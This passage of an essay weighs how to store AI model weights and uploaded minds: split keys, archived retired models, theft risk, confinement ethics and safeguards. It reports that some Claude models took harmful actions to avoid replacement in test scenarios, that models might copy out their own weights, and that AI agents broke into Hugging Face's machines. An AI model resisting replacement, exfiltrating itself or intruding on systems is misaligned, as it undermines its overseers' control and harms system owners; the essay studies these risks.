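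However, the security advantage is smaller than it looks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the end of 2024, notes that a merged project would have fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer components, and might provoke larger and earlier attacks. In the example above, five sites with a 2 percent risk each have a combined risk of 9.6 percent. If attackers concentrated on a single site and raised its risk above 9.6 percent, 4.8 times the original figure, centralizing would have made theft more likely. But an owner who spent all five security budgets on that site could reduce its risk.

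Forethought tentatively guesses that merging Western projects would be bad because it would concentrate power, but considers the question very unclear. A later Forethought essay, *An international project to develop AGI*, favours a jointly governed international project as the best feasible option, but its author is also unsure and lists the concentration of power among the main worries.

Joint owners could split the key to a stored model so that none of them could start it alone. If five governments each held one share and any three shares were enough, three governments could start the model and shut out the other two. Requiring all five shares would prevent this, but any one government could then block the rest, or destroy the model by losing its share. The key gives the governments no control once the model is running. Whoever operates the machine then controls it, so the owners would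 also need to jointly approve what people ask the model to do. For a very capable model, a few well-guarded sites under divided control seem preferable to either a single owner's vault or many full copies.

### Archives of retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. An owner who worried only about theft would instead delete a model as soon as nobody needed it.

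Anthropic gave four downsides to retiring a model. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, so less final retirement might make such behaviour less likely. Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their stated preferences, but does not promise to act on them.

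Storing models is cheap compared with running them. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, while a hundred retired models of 2 terabytes each would fit on ten 20-terabyte drives. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic kept it available as an exception, without promising the same for later models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

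Häggström makes the best argument for deletion in *On model weight preservation*. Developers often discover what a model can do only months after releasing it. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it could design biological weapons, its developer would have to withdraw it quickly. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Häggström also rejects preserving models to keep them from misbehaving. He argues that a company that has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI should not have built that AI.

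A reader of Häggström's post suggested, as a compromise, keeping the dangerous model for a time in an air-gapped, maximum-security facility where safety researchers could study it, and setting a date for permanent deletion. An archive is the easiest store to isolate because it doesn't have to answer queries. A file at rest cannot copy itself out, which removes one of Häggström's dangers until somebody runs the model. Split storage would further reduce the risk of theft, to about 0.4 percent over 50 years on the earlier figures, if the shares are replaced every year and the sites are independent.

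Deletion eliminates that risk but cannot be undone. For most retired models, which newer ones have surpassed in ability, the remaining risk seems worth accepting to keep the option of studying or restoring them. Keeping a model that could help kill large numbers of people would require a specific benefit, such as a planned study of how the ability arose, and the model should be scheduled for deletion after the study ends.

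The promise also lasts only as long as the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025) proposed that others should be able to take over custody if Anthropic ceased to exist, until the weights were safe to release. If independent institutions held the shares, any three of them could restore the archive without the company. They would also have to keep the code that runs each model and be able to find or imitate suitable hardware decades later. The same arrangement could preserve the saved state of an uploaded mind, though copying or deleting a person raises questions that copying a model may not.

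## When the stored program is an uploaded mind

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record what its neurons do, map how they connect, and combine the two in a working model. Zanichelli and colleagues found large advances in all three since 2008, mostly in very small animals. Biologists have complete wiring maps of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, but models of the worm reproduce only a few of its behaviours. The widest single-cell recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about 1 percent of a mouse's. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents the largest brain map so far, a male fruit fly's, which Google and its partners published in September 2026. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Mineault notes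 that a wiring map omits the exact strength and delay of each connection. This omission is one reason to doubt the claim that a company uploaded a fruit fly's brain in March, which appears in *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), an essay from the Indian think tank ORF. Reconstructing and checking one zebrafish neuron costs roughly $100, and at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

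If somebody does upload a mind, the store would hold a file that may be a person, which makes every security failure more serious. A breach of confidentiality would be something like a kidnapping, a breach of integrity would alter somebody's mind, and losing the only copy may be a death.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it reasonable to give at least even odds that a human-like emulation would be conscious and have moral interests. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that those interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, cited in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), raises serious doubt by arguing that consciousness might depend on the particular way brain tissue exchanges electrical and chemical signals. If so, a program that modelled only whole neurons might feel nothing.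 Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the oracle proposal, said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that it is better to assume emulations can suffer. That seems the right assumption for designing a store, because wrongly dismissing a person could allow torture, which is worse than wasting money on protecting a program that feels nothing.

### Whether attackers or defenders win

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connected the danger of emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. In their account, emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing power, but more likely to destabilize world politics if processor time is easy to steal.

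Computing power matters so much because an emulation can be copied, and the available hardware limits how many copies can run at once. Someone who stole one skilled engineer's emulation would need a large amount of processor time to turn that file into a workforce.

Early emulations would need a great deal of hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would need:

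86,000,000,000 neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, so this would fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. The number could be higher if human neurons need more memory than mouse neurons, or lower with better software. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slower processors would also make theft less of a risk, since very few thieves could run a mind that needs thousands of chips.

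Their advice on openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. They concluded that publishing the technology would make it safer if so, but that openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured the first view and recommended open scientific methods and free software.

Eckersley and Sandberg wrote this before AI agents could break into companies' computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran their own code on its machines, which is theft of processor time in Eckersley and Sandberg's sense. The attack is evidence against the optimistic view, at least for ordinary connected computers.

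It doesn't settle the question, though. The agents ran code on only 41 workers, far fewer than an early emulation would need, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within days. To run a person on stolen machines, a thief would have to hold thousands of chips for months without their owners noticing the missing capacity. AI also helps defenders find flaws to fix. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly owners install the fixes, and many are slow.

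A well-built isolated store could keep its own emulations safe even if attackers were breaking into computers everywhere else. But it would not protect those other computers, where somebody could run an emulation from a less careful laboratory. An air gap therefore addresses only part of Eckersley and Sandberg's worry.

Their advice covers both the simulator and the scan with its saved state, which an owner can separate. The simulator is general software, and publishing it would let outsiders look for security flaws and hidden ways to alter a mind. The scan and saved state belong to one person and should stay secret however secure computers become. But publishing the simulator also helps anyone who steals a scan, so the case for openness is weaker now than in 2014, when human attackers were the main concern.

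### What a thief could do with a person

A company whose model is stolen loses money and secrets, and the thief may use the model against other people. If the stolen program is an emulation, the first victim is the emulated person. The thief can secretly run the copy, put it to work, question it or hurt it. The original would feel nothing and might never find out. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) lists illicit copying among the violations that an emulated person could not detect.

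Questioning a copy would be far more effective than questioning a prisoner. If the copy refused to answer, the thief could restore it to the moment before the interrogation and try another approach. The thief would remember every attempt and the copy none. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of getting the answer within 300 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 percent

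A dishonest keeper could do this inside the store and get the result out, since a password or an informant's name is short enough to get past any data limit. An emulation of a former official or of one of the store's own custodians would be an especially valuable target.

The police might find the thief's machines and return the file, which would stop further harm but not undo what had happened to the copies. Each copy that ran long enough to have its own experiences would be a separate person, with memories the original does not share. Deleting these copies would destroy the victims, and nobody knows how to merge them with the original. The rescuers might have to house hundreds of traumatized people who all remember being the same individual.

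Greg Egan's 1995 short story "A Kidnapping" illustrates the leverage this would give a criminal. Hackers contact a man and threaten a digital copy of his wife, which they have reconstructed from his memories of her. The wife herself is safe and has never had her brain scanned. She thinks he should ignore them, but he pays. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the hostage would be a simulation of the wife rather than an emulation, because nobody copied the workings of her brain. It might still be able to suffer, and the husband cannot tell whether it can. As in the story, refusing to be scanned may not fully protect a person if somebody close to them has been scanned.

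Brain scans could be worth stealing long before anyone can run them. ORF compares recordings of brain activity to encrypted messages that spies collect now and hope to decrypt later. Someone who volunteered for a detailed scan after death, decades before emulation worked, would depend on the archive staying closed the whole time, because later security improvements could not protect a copy that had already been stolen.

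The size of an emulation would help protect it at first. A 1.3-petabyte file would take about 65,000 years to transmit at 5 kilobits per second. But the same file would fit on 65 drives of 20 terabytes each, which two corrupt technicians could load into a van.

### What isolation does to the person inside

Chomanski defines someone as extremely vulnerable when they need something to flourish, only one source can provide it, and that source is free to withhold it. He then treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. It falls if there are more independent sources, the thing matters less, or rules limit the source's discretion.

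A single isolated store protects an uploaded mind poorly against the store's own keepers. They supply the electricity and hardware the emulation needs to run. They also control everything it perceives because, as Gizmodo explains, an emulated brain needs an emulated body in a simulated environment to function properly. The keepers could remove the person's sight or speech by changing a setting, then erase the person's memory of the change so that they wouldn't know to complain.

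An uploaded person in an air-gapped store could not leave or call anyone. Friends outside could not tell whether the person was silent because of illness, a pause in the simulation, or a keeper who was blocking messages. The isolation that stops thieves therefore also hides abuse, and a more secure store may be a worse place to live. A fast simulation would make this much worse. At 1,000 times normal speed, a month between inspections would last more than 83 years for the person inside. Early emulations would probably run slower than real time. At the speed of Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation, more than two months would pass outside for each day they experienced.

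Much of this isolation is not needed to prevent theft. Speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or 120 bits per second as plain text. A link limited to 5 kilobits per second could carry forty such conversations at once as text, or a compressed voice call, yet copying the emulation out over it would still take tens of thousands of years. Even an owner who insisted on a true air gap would have no security reason to cut off all communication, because a courier could carry letters and recorded messages every day. The person would still have no live company from outside, and everything sent in would need screening.

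Treating an emulation well is also a security measure. Custodians who talk to it every day may come to see it as a colleague or a prisoner. If it is mistreated, even a loyal custodian may see smuggling it out as a rescue. In the boxing argument, a custodian who opens the boundary is a victim of manipulation, but a custodian who freed an innocent person might be right to do so.

#### Whether confinement can be justified

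Bradley and Saad describe an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and tests her for safety. It confines her to its research centre, watches her thoughts, and deceives her into believing she has escaped. When she makes an undesirable choice, engineers erase her memory and alter her mind. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her. They reason that Emma is innocent, and that confining an innocent human would be wrong no matter how pleasant the prison was.

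The company could reply that letting Emma out would be worse. An emulation can run fast and copy itself, and a thousand copies of a hostile expert could do enormous damage. Bradley and Saad accept that such treatment might be justifiable in principle. But they distrust arguments for harming a few outsiders for everyone else's good, because people have used them to defend many atrocities. They also think a company that knowingly created the danger has a weak claim to self-defence. Some companies would argue that a less ethical rival will otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasoned this way, their fear of being beaten would itself cause a race.

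These objections are strong against creating Emma in order to confine her, but weaker once an emulation exists, because its keepers then have only imperfect options. Confining it can be compared to quarantine, in which governments sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong but carry a dangerous infection. Most people accept quarantine if the danger is real, the confinement is as short and comfortable as possible, and someone independent reviews it. An emulation might pose a real danger because it could spread or be stolen. Confinement to prevent theft is easier to defend because it partly protects the emulated person.

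On this view, confining an uploaded mind could be justified for a limited period, with contact and an outside review, while its keepers improved security or looked for a safer place to store it. It would be much harder to justify confining someone permanently because they were useful there.

Consent would help only up to a point. Someone who chose to be uploaded could agree to the store's rules in advance, and Chomanski suggests that such people could arrange their own protection before the procedure. He compares an emulation's dependence on others with ordinary cases, such as that of airline passengers, who choose to depend on the airline and do so only until they land. An emulation might change its mind on the first day, and its earlier consent would then mean little unless the emulation could tell someone outside and get them to act.

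### Remedies that exist and remedies that do not

Sandberg proposed strict privacy for emulated people and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since that hardware is in a sense their body. He added that encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware might help. Others have proposed deletion, inspectors and a right to leave. Engineers already have parts of several of these safeguards, but nobody has implemented any of them for a human emulation.

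| Remedy | What exists in 2026 | What is only an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on encrypted data | Working methods for limited calculations | Running a whole mind this way |
| Hardware that resists copying | Chips that encrypt what leaves them; keys tied to one chip | Hardware that lets a mind move but not multiply |
| Reliable deletion | Destroying drives or keys in one's own possession | Proof that a thief or former keeper has deleted every copy |
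| Outside inspectors | Inspectors for prisons, laboratories and data centres | An inspectorate with access to emulations |
| A right to leave or be stopped | Comparable rights for humans | Any such right for an emulation |

#### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, a number is encrypted by raising it to the third power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. This turns 4 into 31 and 5 into 26. A machine given only 31 and 26 can multiply them, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which is 14. The key holder decrypts this by raising 14 to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 20, which is 4 × 5.

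Numbers this small give no real secrecy, and multiplication alone cannot simulate a brain. Newer methods also handle addition and can, in principle, perform any calculation. They are much slower than ordinary computing and handle comparisons especially poorly. A simulated neuron needs constant comparisons because it fires when its input passes a threshold.

Most discussion of running emulations in encrypted form is informal. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from the newsletter Dragonsphere Report, quotes a programmer who had built a small encrypted neural network for the US Department of Defense. The programmer joked that the method either restricts the mathematics or "takes a million years". The newsletter's writer disclaims any expertise. Nobody has measured the slowdown for a human emulation, since none exists. If encryption slowed a real-time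 emulation by a factor of 10,000, one day of the person's life would take about 27 years to run.

Even a fast version would leave most of the problem unsolved, because it would protect a person's privacy much better than their welfare. A thief who copied the encrypted mind and the public material needed to compute on it could keep running it. The thief could not read its thoughts or answers, and so could not interrogate it or use it for unpaid work. But the copy might still be conscious and suffer if the thief fed it distressing input. Encryption would also hide any suffering from inspectors unless a trusted outsider held the key.

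#### Hardware that resists copying

Like model weights, an emulation would be most exposed while running. Tygar and Yee pointed out the same weakness in encrypted commercial software. Lie, Thekkath and colleagues designed a processor to solve this in *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software*. It has internal compartments that cannot read one another's data, and it encrypts everything that leaves the machine. Recent AI chips do some of this.

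Another component, a physically unclonable function, uses tiny accidental differences between chips to produce a key that only one chip can reproduce. Manufacturers already use these functions to store keys. The newsletter suggests using them for emulations, so that a stolen file would be useless on any other machine.

Without spare copies, an uploaded person spread across thousands of chips would lose part of their mind whenever a chip failed, and hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily. The system would need spare copies of every part and a way to move a mind to new hardware. Any mechanism that can move a mind can probably copy it unless the old machine reliably erases its version. The person should have a say in whether backups exist, because a backup protects them from accidental death but gives thieves another target.

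#### Deletion

An owner can delete an encrypted file today by destroying every copy of its key, which is much quicker than wiping petabytes of data. This works only if nobody else has copied the key or kept an unencrypted version. No one can prove that a thief, or a former keeper who says the file is gone, has neither. There is no known way to force deletion on a computer that somebody else controls, though people in online discussions have called for guaranteed deletion of digital minds.

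Deletion also gives the keepers a quick way to kill someone and destroy the evidence. Backups do not remove this danger. Bradley and Saad argue that keeping them reduces wrongful destruction but means wrongfully creating more people, and they ask what would stop somebody from eventually destroying the backups. An owner could split the deletion key, like the key to the weights, and give one share to someone who represents the emulated person.

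#### Outside inspectors

Chomanski is sceptical of official protectors because they are imperfect people, just like the keepers. Licensing boards can fall under the influence of those they license. He cites several studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Review boards for research on humans lack good measures of whether they work. Bradley and Saad think a welfare officer inside the company would help but be far from enough.

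This is a good argument against relying on one inspectorate, but a weaker one against having any. Prison inspectors miss a lot, but prisons without them are probably worse. The harder problem is that a keeper could show inspectors one contented copy while mistreating another. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity, since a hidden emulation would at first need thousands of processors. They could also require the hardware to record every start, pause, copy and restored memory, and to send the record out over a one-way link. Regular messages from the emulated person should go directly to the inspectors, who would visit if one didn't arrive.

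Emulated animals would probably come before emulated humans, and would have the least protection. They could not describe their treatment, and Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He suggests letting outsiders sue on an animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. If the animal were held in an isolated store, those outsiders would first need access to some evidence of its treatment.

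#### Leaving and being stopped

Chomanski prefers competition to a central protector. Emulated people who earned money could pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose which country to belong to, and leave if they were badly treated. A single store with no way out is almost the opposite of this arrangement. Several isolated stores under different owners would be closer to it, with couriers carrying a person between them on encrypted drives.

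Moving an uploaded mind means copying a file and deleting the original. If the old keeper secretly saved a copy, one version of the person would wake up in the new store while another remained in the old one. A right to leave therefore depends on the old keeper deleting every copy, which nobody can yet verify from outside. The risk would be lower if representatives of both stores and the emulated person destroyed the old key together, or if the chips holding the key had never released it. An emulation with no money, or whose work nobody wanted, would also need somebody else to pay for the move.

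Some emulations might want to stop running. Sandberg warned in Live Science's article that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, whom their makers would have a duty to look after and might not be allowed to switch off. He was unsure whether it would be acceptable to store them until somebody could build a better version. A pause would end any suffering at once and leave the decision about deletion open, an option no human patient has. The keepers could grant a pause on request and delete the file only after an independent person had confirmed, more than once, that the emulation wanted to be deleted. But an emulation that agreed to a pause would be trusting the keepers, or their successors, to decide whether it ever woke up.
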